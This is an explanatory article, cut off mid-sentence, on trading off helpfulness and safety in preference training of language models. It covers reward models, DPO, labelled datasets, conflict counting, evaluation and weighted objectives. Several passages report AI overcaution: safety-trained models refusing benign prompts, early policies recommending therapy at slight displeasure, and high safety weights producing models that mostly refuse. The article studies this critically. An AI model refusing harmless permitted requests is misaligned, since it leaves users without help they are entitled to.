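# Balancing helpfulness and safety in the preference training of language models

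## How a model is trained on preferences, and why two objectives can conflict

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two answers is better. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good written answers. The judges may be people or other models. They mainly consider helpfulness, which is how well an answer does what the user asked, and safety, which is how far it avoids causing harm. Many papers call safety harmlessness. For most requests, the same answer is best on both counts. A correct bread recipe, for example, is helpful and harms nobody. The two objectives conflict for a minority of requests, where the most helpful answer is not the safest.

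Suppose a user writes that an old acquaintance has moved away and stopped replying to messages, and asks how to find out where that person lives now. The user may be a worried friend, a creditor or a stalker, and the message gives no way to tell. Three possible answers:

- Answer A gives the full method: which people-search services to pay for, which public records list addresses, and how to work out a street from photographs that relatives have posted.
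- Answer B reads, in full, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."
- Answer C declines to locate the person but suggests passing a letter through a mutual friend, explains how to ask a court about delivering legal papers, and says whom to call if the worry is about the person's welfare.

The order on helpfulness is A, C, B. On safety it is B, C, A, because B reveals nothing and C reveals very little. These orders are opposites, so a judge of helpfulness and a judge of safety will disagree about every pair. Many readers would probably choose C, although neither ranking puts it first. The case for C is that it is only slightly less safe than B and much more useful, but rankings omit the size of such differences. If the user really is a worried friend, B is also an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request.

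### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one of them labelled better on a stated objective. We write $y_w$ for the better answer and $y_l$ for the worse. Developers use comparisons largely because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

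A pair records only an order. Training needs a number for each answer, the reward $r(x,y)$, and a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

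Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces the reward as a single number. Developers train it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

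The Bradley-Terry model allows for noisy judges, but not for judges who are answering different questions. Suppose half the labels on the pair A and C come from people judging helpfulness, who pick A, and half from people judging safety, who pick C. The best-fitting gap is then zero, so the reward model scores the two answers equally, although neither group considers them equally good. If three quarters of the labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of A. The balance between the objectives then comes from the number of labels of each kind rather than from a deliberate choice.

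### The objective and its solution

The policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. Training it only to maximise reward tends to go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model, holding out the other. Early in training, the two reward models gave the policies' answers similar scores, but later the held-out model gave lower scores.

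The standard remedy is a penalty for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. Beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of the penalty. Practice has varied considerably. Bai and colleagues, for example, set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

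This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on the last term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi = \pi^*$.

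In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over beta, and rescales. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and shows what beta does:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

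If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. The ratio rises to 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and to about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a mild preference into a near-certainty, and it amplifies errors in the reward in the same way.

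The reference probability also matters. If the starting model answers requests like the one about the address with either full instructions or a stock refusal, answer C starts out rare and needs a correspondingly higher reward to become common. The reward $r$ can also be a weighted sum of a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, and the solution keeps the same form.

### Direct preference optimisation

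Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids the sum by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them with the reward model and updating the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This works, but it requires training several models and sampling answers throughout the policy's training.

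Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy itself plays the part of the reward model:

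$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. The implicit reward of an answer is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the reward margin is the implicit reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Training is now ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs.

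Each step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by beta and by the factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. When a pair's reward margin reaches 3, the factor is about 0.05 and the pair hardly changes the model. A pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −3, has a factor of about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this scaling, training could make the language model degenerate.

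In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Many variants have followed. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same equations and sort the variants by which component of the loss they change.

DPO does not by itself resolve conflicts between objectives, because it fits one implicit reward per answer, just as a reward model fits one explicit reward. If half the labels rank A above C and half rank C above A, the loss on that pair is lowest when the reward margin is zero. At that margin, the policy produces A and C in the same proportion as the reference model did.

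### How the conflict came to light

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and pointed out that helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict whenever a user wanted help with something harmful. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A month later, Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and measured the tension between them directly, which to their knowledge nobody had done. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the two separate and started from models trained on helpfulness feedback alone. Later work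 tried to separate the objectives within the training procedure, and Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) describe three such methods in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Safe RLHF fits one model for reward and another for safety, then maximises reward while keeping safety above a minimum. MODPO and C-DPO, both extensions of DPO, use weighted sums of reward and safety.

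Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on helpfulness comparisons and others only on harmlessness comparisons. When tested on the other kind, the models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that had learned nothing about safety would score near 50%, so the helpfulness-trained models were systematically choosing the more harmful answer, presumably because it was more forthcoming. This conflict would not arise between two unrelated skills. When the same researchers mixed their dialogue comparisons with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did equally well on both.

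Mixing the two kinds of data helped large models most. When Bai and colleagues increased the multiplier on the loss for safety comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They tentatively suggest that the reward model first classifies the request and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models classify requests more accurately. If so, much of the measured conflict comes from misclassified requests and should shrink as models improve. The conflict would remain for the request about the acquaintance's address, because the text doesn't contain enough information to classify it.

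Many early trained policies also gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to users who had expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the safety data. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two, and the conversation then continued from that one. These comparisons can show that one reply is safer than another, but they contain few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so training did little to move the policy from merely safer replies towards thoughtful ones. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have workers pick the best reply instead.

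Newer evidence suggests that the interference can also be traced to particular neurons. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness, some on safety and some on both. The safety-only models chose correctly on 98.7% of test prompts that deserve a refusal but on only 5.8% of those that deserve an answer. Nearly half of the neurons associated with one objective were also associated with the other. These shared neurons made up under 5% of the network. Copying their activations into the mixed model pushed its scores in one direction when they came from the helpfulness-only model and in the opposite direction when they came from the safety-only model.

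Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the mixed models often did worse than the specialists, and this finding needs more careful interpretation. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on safety tests. But two specialists with opposite habits will between them get most items right on any test, and no single model can match the pair. On one adversarial instruction-following test, the safety-only models scored 74%, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. There the mixed models had ended up behaving like the helpfulness-only ones. All 54 models were also small, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and Bai and colleagues had found the conflict to be worst in small models.

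### Pareto front and alignment tax

The Pareto front helps in judging whether a training method has resolved any of the conflict between helpfulness and safety. It is the set of results in which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. Answers A, B and C all lie on it, since switching from any one of them to another makes the answer less helpful or less safe. Trained models have a Pareto front too. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's grades for four openly available models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 graded them on a scale of 1 to 10, for helpfulness on general tasks and for safety on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards.

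| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | On the front of these four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.56 | 3.75 | yes |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 6.51 | 6.55 | yes |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 7.27 | 2.63 | no, Mistral is better on both |
| WizardLM-7B | 5.09 | 5.04 | no, LLaMA2 is better on both |

The choice between the Mistral and LLaMA2 models depends on priorities, but either of the other two would be the wrong choice on these measures whatever the priorities. Similarly, if a paper reports a gain in safety but omits helpfulness, its method may only have moved the model along the front, trading helpfulness for safety.

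Alignment tax is what a model loses on one ability or objective when developers train it on another. Early papers used the term for losses in general ability. Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and recovered most of the loss by continuing some of the original pretraining during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found severe losses in small models, but scores held steady or rose in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues apply the term to the objectives themselves, so a loss of helpfulness from safety training counts as alignment tax.

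A model's size does not seem to determine how much ability it loses through alignment. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.2 to 65.5, while the slightly larger Llama 3.1 lost only about 2 points. Both improved on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 16.7-point drop.

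### The decisions in order

Anyone training such a model must first decide what to measure. If judges mark only which reply is "better", their labels combine helpfulness and safety, and no later step can reliably separate the two. Collecting separate labels costs more, and the instructions given to the judges matter as much as the number of labels, as the replies about therapy showed.

After measuring helpfulness and safety separately, the developer needs to decide how to balance them. The developer can give each reward a weight, or set a minimum level of safety and maximize helpfulness while meeting it. Without an explicit target, the balance will depend on the proportions of helpfulness and safety data used in training.

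A model can be trained on both objectives at once or on one after the other. Wachi and colleagues favour training in stages, partly because each stage can then use its own dataset and even its own algorithm, whereas MODPO and C-DPO need safety and helpfulness information about the same answers. The risk is that later stages may undo part of what earlier ones achieved.

Finally, the developer must decide whether the balance can still be adjusted after training. Guo and colleagues put a preference score such as Helpfulness:5 in the prompt, so that one model can behave differently for different users. An adjustable balance is harder to test before release than a fixed one, and the developer must also decide who may lower the safety score.

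## Measuring helpfulness and safety separately

To balance helpfulness and safety, a developer needs labels for each and a way to score the trained model on each. Public preference datasets differ in whether the same answers have both labels.

### What the datasets contain

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from Peking University in which annotators compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for safety. Working with an AI system, the annotators also marked whether each answer was harmful, which of 19 categories of harm applied, and how severe the harm was on a three-level scale. The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 labelled comparisons, some of which have a single overall judgement instead of separate ones for helpfulness and safety. BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group, also has separate labels for the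 two objectives.

Separate labels for helpfulness and safety seem easier to give than a single label for overall quality. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of safety labels, but on only 61.7% of overall labels. Training on separate labels may also produce better models. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on separate labels, it beat the untrained version on safety in 94.0% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 87.4%. With overall labels, the figures were 88.6% and 84.3%. But the researchers also used a different training algorithm for each version, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

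HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data described in the previous section, has about 160,000 comparisons, and the helpfulness and safety comparisons come from different conversations. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) checked up to 9,000 training pairs for each objective for overlap. Only 0.86% of the prompts appeared in both sets, and no pair appeared with its label reversed. Any conflict between the objectives in this dataset therefore doesn't come from two judges disagreeing about the same pair.

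The HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback datasets score each answer on several attributes, but not on safety. HelpSteer2 covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback covers instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues made preference pairs from HelpSteer2 by matching answers to the same prompt whose scores on an attribute differed by at least one point, which left 2,229 training pairs for verbosity and 1,878 for coherence. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether a method handles several objectives, but not whether it handles the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

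Results on PKU-SafeRLHF may not be comparable across papers, because papers can use different releases or subsets of the dataset. Wachi and colleagues describe it as having more than 30,000 expert evaluations and 14 risk categories, evidently an earlier release than the one with 19 categories. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a subset of 10,000.

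A more serious problem is that the safer of two answers may still be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe, which is roughly what one would expect from helpfulness comparisons, where the rejected answer is merely less useful. The 82.2% figure is harder to reconcile with Bhandari and colleagues' description of the preferred helpful answers in their PKU-SafeRLHF data as predominantly benign. Different releases or subsets may explain the discrepancy, and one automated judge is not a reliable authority on either dataset. But *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) had already found preferred answers labelled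 unsafe in a PKU dataset of 297,000 conversations, and kept about 105,000 pairs after filtering. Anyone using such data for safety training should check the label on each answer as well as the preference between them.

### Counting the conflicts

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, give the natural definition of a conflict: two objectives conflict on a pair if their labels name different winners. With $N$ pairs that carry both labels, the conflict rate is

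$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y_H(i) \neq Y_S(i)\,\big],$$

where $Y_H$ is the winner on helpfulness and $Y_S$ the winner on safety. A rate of 0 means that the labels always agree. At 50%, knowing one label gives no help in guessing the other (provided neither label favours the answer listed first), and above 50% the objectives are opposed more often than not.

It helps to split the count by whether the answers are safe in themselves. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, with these invented counts:

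| Answers in the pair | Pairs | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 400 | 190 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 450 | 160 |
| Both unsafe | 150 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 |

The conflict rate is 42%, but the developer faces a hard choice only in the 160 pairs in the middle row, where the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe. When both answers are safe, the developer can reasonably prefer the more helpful one. When both are unsafe, the model shouldn't learn to produce either.

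Some of the 420 conflicts will also be labelling errors. Suppose every pair has a true winner on each objective, and annotators make independent mistakes at a constant rate. If $a_H$ and $a_S$ are the rates at which two annotators agree on helpfulness and on safety, then

$$1 - 2c_{\text{observed}} = \sqrt{(2a_H - 1)(2a_S - 1)}\;\big(1 - 2c_{\text{true}}\big).$$

With the agreement rates from *Safe RLHF*, the square root is about 0.35. Noise alone would then produce a 32% conflict rate between two objectives that never truly conflicted. The observed 42% in the example would correspond to a true rate of about 27%. The assumptions are crude, since annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs, and quality checks may remove some errors. But a raw count with no estimate of annotator agreement probably overstates the conflict considerably.

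In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often two objectives conflict, though for summaries rather than safety. They used 92,858 pairs of summaries with human labels for quality, and treated the shorter summary as the winner on conciseness. The winners differed on 60% of the pairs. If a developer trained with DPO on both labels at equal weight, the two gradients from each of those pairs would have the same size and opposite directions at the start of training, so they would cancel exactly and only the other 40% of the pairs would change the model.

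Developers should therefore count the conflicting pairs before choosing a method. If conflicts are rare, mixing the two kinds of data loses little. If they are common, the developer has to decide explicitly which objective takes priority and by how much. Vu and colleagues found that deleting conflicting pairs indiscriminately can make the trained model worse. If the two objectives have no pairs in common, as in HH-RLHF, methods that need both labels on the same answers require further labelling. The developer could then estimate the conflict rate by having annotators add the missing label to a random sample. With 400 pairs, the standard error of that estimate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

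The count also depends on how researchers draw their subsets. Bhandari and colleagues found no exactly reversed labels in their PKU-SafeRLHF subsets either, although many pairs in that dataset have both labels.

When the objectives share no pairs, researchers can also train on one objective and test on the other. Bhandari and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the next table shows their results. Each figure is the percentage of held-out pairs on which training moved the model towards the better answer, so 50% means no overall change.

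| Dataset | Objectives | Trained on the first, tested on the second | Trained on the second, tested on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | safety, helpfulness | 38.1% | 41.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 51.2% | 45.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | safety, helpfulness | 51.4% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction-following, honesty | 84.3% | 85.8% |

HH-RLHF shows a clear conflict in both directions, even though no pair has contradictory labels. In UltraFeedback the objectives are nearly interchangeable, so a method can do well there without resolving much conflict between them. More surprisingly, training on helpfulness alone improved safety in PKU-SafeRLHF. The more helpful answer in that subset must often have been the safer one too. These results come from single training runs of one model, but the differences between datasets are large enough that I expect the broad pattern to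 hold.

### Win rates and the judges behind them

The most common measure of a trained model is its win rate. A judge, usually a stronger language model, compares the trained model's answers with those of a baseline. The win rate is the trained model's wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. The developer measures the win rate once for helpfulness and once for safety.

The choice of prompts can distort measurements of helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* judged both helpfulness and safety on the same red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. When Wachi and colleagues tried this, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. A judge may well treat a polite refusal of a dangerous request as helpful. The refusal then counts toward both scores, without any test of whether the model can still answer ordinary questions.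 Wachi and colleagues therefore judged helpfulness on 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, and safety on 83 red-team prompts. This difference matters when comparing their helpfulness results with those of *Safe RLHF*.

These are small samples. At a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 83 prompts and 9 points with 129. The win rates that Chen and colleagues report for their own method on BeaverTails are all consistent with a set of 83 prompts where a tie counts as half a win. Many are between 47% and 55%, which is too close to 50% to show that either method is better.

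Their comparison also shows a problem with asking a judge for one overall verdict. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to consider both objectives but put safety first. When they trained with a high weight on safety, their method gave up a little safety for much more helpfulness, so its win rates against some rival methods were modest. A judge with different instructions might have preferred it by a wide margin. The verdict reflects the balance the evaluators chose when they wrote the judge's prompt. Overall labels in the training data have the same problem.

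Human and machine judges can also disagree about how much better one model is than another. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* used both to compare a DPO-trained model with another model on helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF. The human judges called 11.8% of the comparisons ties, and GPT-4 called 57.8% ties. The leading model's wins exceeded its losses by 58.8 percentage points according to the humans, but by only 26.5 according to GPT-4. Both put the same model ahead, so in this case GPT-4 was good enough to rank the models but not to measure the gap between them. Judges may also favour the longer answer or the one they see first. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for the order bias, while reporting average answer lengths exposes the length bias but doesn't remove it.

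An overall preference is weak evidence about safety, even when the person giving it is qualified to judge safety and has done so. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' overall preferences between two medical answers with the same clinicians' ratings of each answer's safety. For harmlessness, 46.0% of the preferred answers were rated no higher than the rejected one, and 19.8% of the votes went to an answer with no advantage on any safety dimension. These figures include ties, so they don't show that clinicians often chose the more dangerous answer.

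### Scores from reward models

Reward-model scores can show small improvements that a win rate misses. But their zero point is arbitrary, so a reader can't tell from a safety score of 2 whether the answer is acceptable.

Ji and colleagues get round this with a cost model, a reward model for harm in which higher scores are worse. Its training includes a term that classifies each answer separately:

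$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big), \qquad s(y) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is harmless.} \end{cases}$$

This pushes the cost $C$ above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones, so zero marks the boundary between them. Ji and colleagues then compared the scores with human safety grades. Zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where their annotators also drew the line between unsafe and safe.

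The main danger is scoring a model with the same reward model used to train it. Bai and colleagues showed in a split-data experiment that this can inflate the result. A separate reward model is better, but it is only partly independent if it learned from the same labels. For example, Chen and colleagues trained on BeaverTails and scored the results with two models from the BeaverTails project.

Papers often call the scoring model an oracle, which overstates its authority. Vu and colleagues use the term for both the source of their training labels and the reward they report at the end. If the same model supplied both, a higher score shows closer agreement with that model, and measuring any effect on people's judgements would require a separate test.

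Averaging the two scores can also hide a poor result on one of them. Vu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which pairs to pay annotators to label, using PKU-SafeRLHF. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, random selection gave an average reward of 8.27, but only 3.79 on the weaker objective. APO, an existing method that selects pairs by uncertainty, had a lower average, 7.87, but scored 5.30 on the weaker objective. The average also depends on the reward models' scales, since doubling one doubles that objective's influence. Reporting both scores is safer and lets readers combine them.

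### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Preference accuracy does not use judges. The evaluator takes pairs of answers that the model did not see in training and checks whether its probabilities favour the better one. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but papers define the measure in at least two ways.

Bhandari and colleagues count a pair as correct if its reward margin is positive, meaning that training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Kumar and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the trained model gives the better answer the higher log-probability. Suppose the base model's log-probability for the better answer is 4 lower than for the worse answer, and training narrows the gap to 1. This pair is correct by the first definition but wrong by the second. An untrained model scores 50% by the first definition, because every margin is zero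 and ties earn half credit, but could score almost anything by the second.

The size of the reward margin measures how strongly the model has learned a preference, though it doesn't always move in the same direction as accuracy, as a later section shows. Margins also aren't comparable between datasets. After safety training, Bhandari and colleagues measured an average margin of 14.07 and an accuracy of 95.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.93 and 67.0% on HH-RLHF. Many of their PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contain a refusal-style answer and a plainly unsafe one, so a model could get most of those right by learning to recognise refusals, without learning much about harm.

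Both versions of accuracy test a model on answers it did not write. A model may rank these answers correctly and still write unsafe ones, so accuracy is better suited to monitoring training than to deciding whether a model is ready for users.

### Refusals in both directions

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score on a safety test made only of harmful requests. Wachi and colleagues report that *Safe RLHF* training often pushes models towards harmless but unhelpful answers.

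Evaluators need to measure both the harmful response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it declines. XSTest measures over-refusal with benign prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale. Ordinary benign prompts, such as a request for a bread recipe, would reveal little over-refusal because even an overcautious model usually answers them.

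Kumar and colleagues report both the harmful response rate and the over-refusal rate. Their training method, which presents preference pairs from easy to hard, lowered the harmful response rate on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO, averaged over three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero, so the gain in safety didn't come from refusing everything that sounded dangerous. However, they started from versions of the models whose built-in safeguards had been removed. Those models probably had little tendency to refuse, and the result might not carry over to a model that is already cautious.

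Sorting answers into only refusals and compliance also leaves no place for partial help. In the example of the acquaintance's address, an evaluator could count both answer C and the one-line answer B as refusals. A third category would distinguish them. Without it, a developer might discard training that had taught the model the behaviour most readers would want.

### Scoring a whole front

Some methods produce a set of models that balance helpfulness and safety differently. Comparing two such sets requires a measure of the whole Pareto front, usually hypervolume. With two objectives, hypervolume is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point to each model's scores, counting overlaps once. The reference point must be worse than every model on both objectives.

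Take the four models from the previous section that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, with a reference point of 1 on both scales. LLaMA2, at 6.51 for helpfulness and 6.55 for safety, covers $5.51 \times 5.55 = 30.6$. Mistral, at 7.56 and 3.75, covers $6.56 \times 2.75 = 18.0$. The two rectangles overlap in an area of $5.51 \times 2.75 = 15.2$, so together they cover

$$30.6 + 18.0 - 15.2 = 33.4.$$

Zephyr and WizardLM add nothing to the hypervolume because their rectangles lie entirely inside those of the better models. The measure's main advantage is that it always increases when a model improves the front.

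The weakness of this measure is that the ranking can depend on the reference point. With the reference point at 1 for both helpfulness and safety, LLaMA2 alone covers an area of 30.6 and Mistral alone covers 18.0. If an evaluator considers any helpfulness grade below 6 worthless and moves the reference point to 6 for helpfulness, leaving it at 1 for safety, LLaMA2's area falls to $0.51 \times 5.55 = 2.8$ and Mistral's to $1.56 \times 2.75 = 4.3$, so Mistral wins. An evaluator should fix the reference point before seeing any results, and publish the individual scores so that others can recalculate with a different one.

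## Setting the target: weights, constraints and rules

A developer who has separate scores for helpfulness and safety must still decide how the two together define a good policy. The developer can add the scores with a weight on one of them, maximise helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety, use a rule to switch between the scores, or multiply them. These choices can produce quite different models from the same labels and training algorithm.

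The request for an acquaintance's address shows the differences in numbers. Answer A gave full instructions for finding the person, B was a one-line refusal, and C declined but suggested other routes. Suppose the reference model and two reward models give these invented values:

| Answer | Reference probability | Helpfulness reward | Safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
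| C | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Beta is 1 unless stated otherwise. For simplicity, B and C have the same safety reward, although B is really slightly safer.

### Weighted sums

The simplest target is the helpfulness reward $r_H$ plus a weight $w$ times the safety reward $r_S$. The closed-form solution from the first section then gives

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_H(x,y) + w\, r_S(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

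At a weight of 1, the combined rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the combined reward gives 0.50, 0.68 and 1.85, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. Other weights give:

| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.74 | −1.40 |
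| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 1.33 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The reference model's average safety is −0.5, so training on helpfulness alone makes the model less safe than it was at the start.

A weighted sum is easy to use, because any method that trains on one reward can train on the sum. But the weight is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. A developer who knows only that a model was trained with "weight 1 on safety" can't tell how often it gives answer A.

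A high weight can also cause over-refusal. In the table, C is 2.7 times as likely as B at every weight, because the two are equally safe and C is one point more helpful. Now suppose the safety model scores B, the bare refusal, slightly higher than C, with a reward of 1.2. At any weight above 5, B then has a higher combined reward than C. A developer who kept raising the weight to eliminate the last few instances of A would end up with a model that mostly refuses.

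Developers who want several models to choose from often train them at evenly spaced weights, and the table shows why this can work poorly. On a plot of average safety against average helpfulness, the models at weights 0 and 0.5 are 1.07 apart. The distances for the next three steps of 0.5 are 0.99, 0.40 and 0.11, so the models at weights 1.5 and 2 are close to duplicates.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive how fast the optimal policy moves along the Pareto front as the weight changes. They weight one reward by $a$ and the other by $1-a$, and count the KL penalty as part of both objectives. For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers, the speed is

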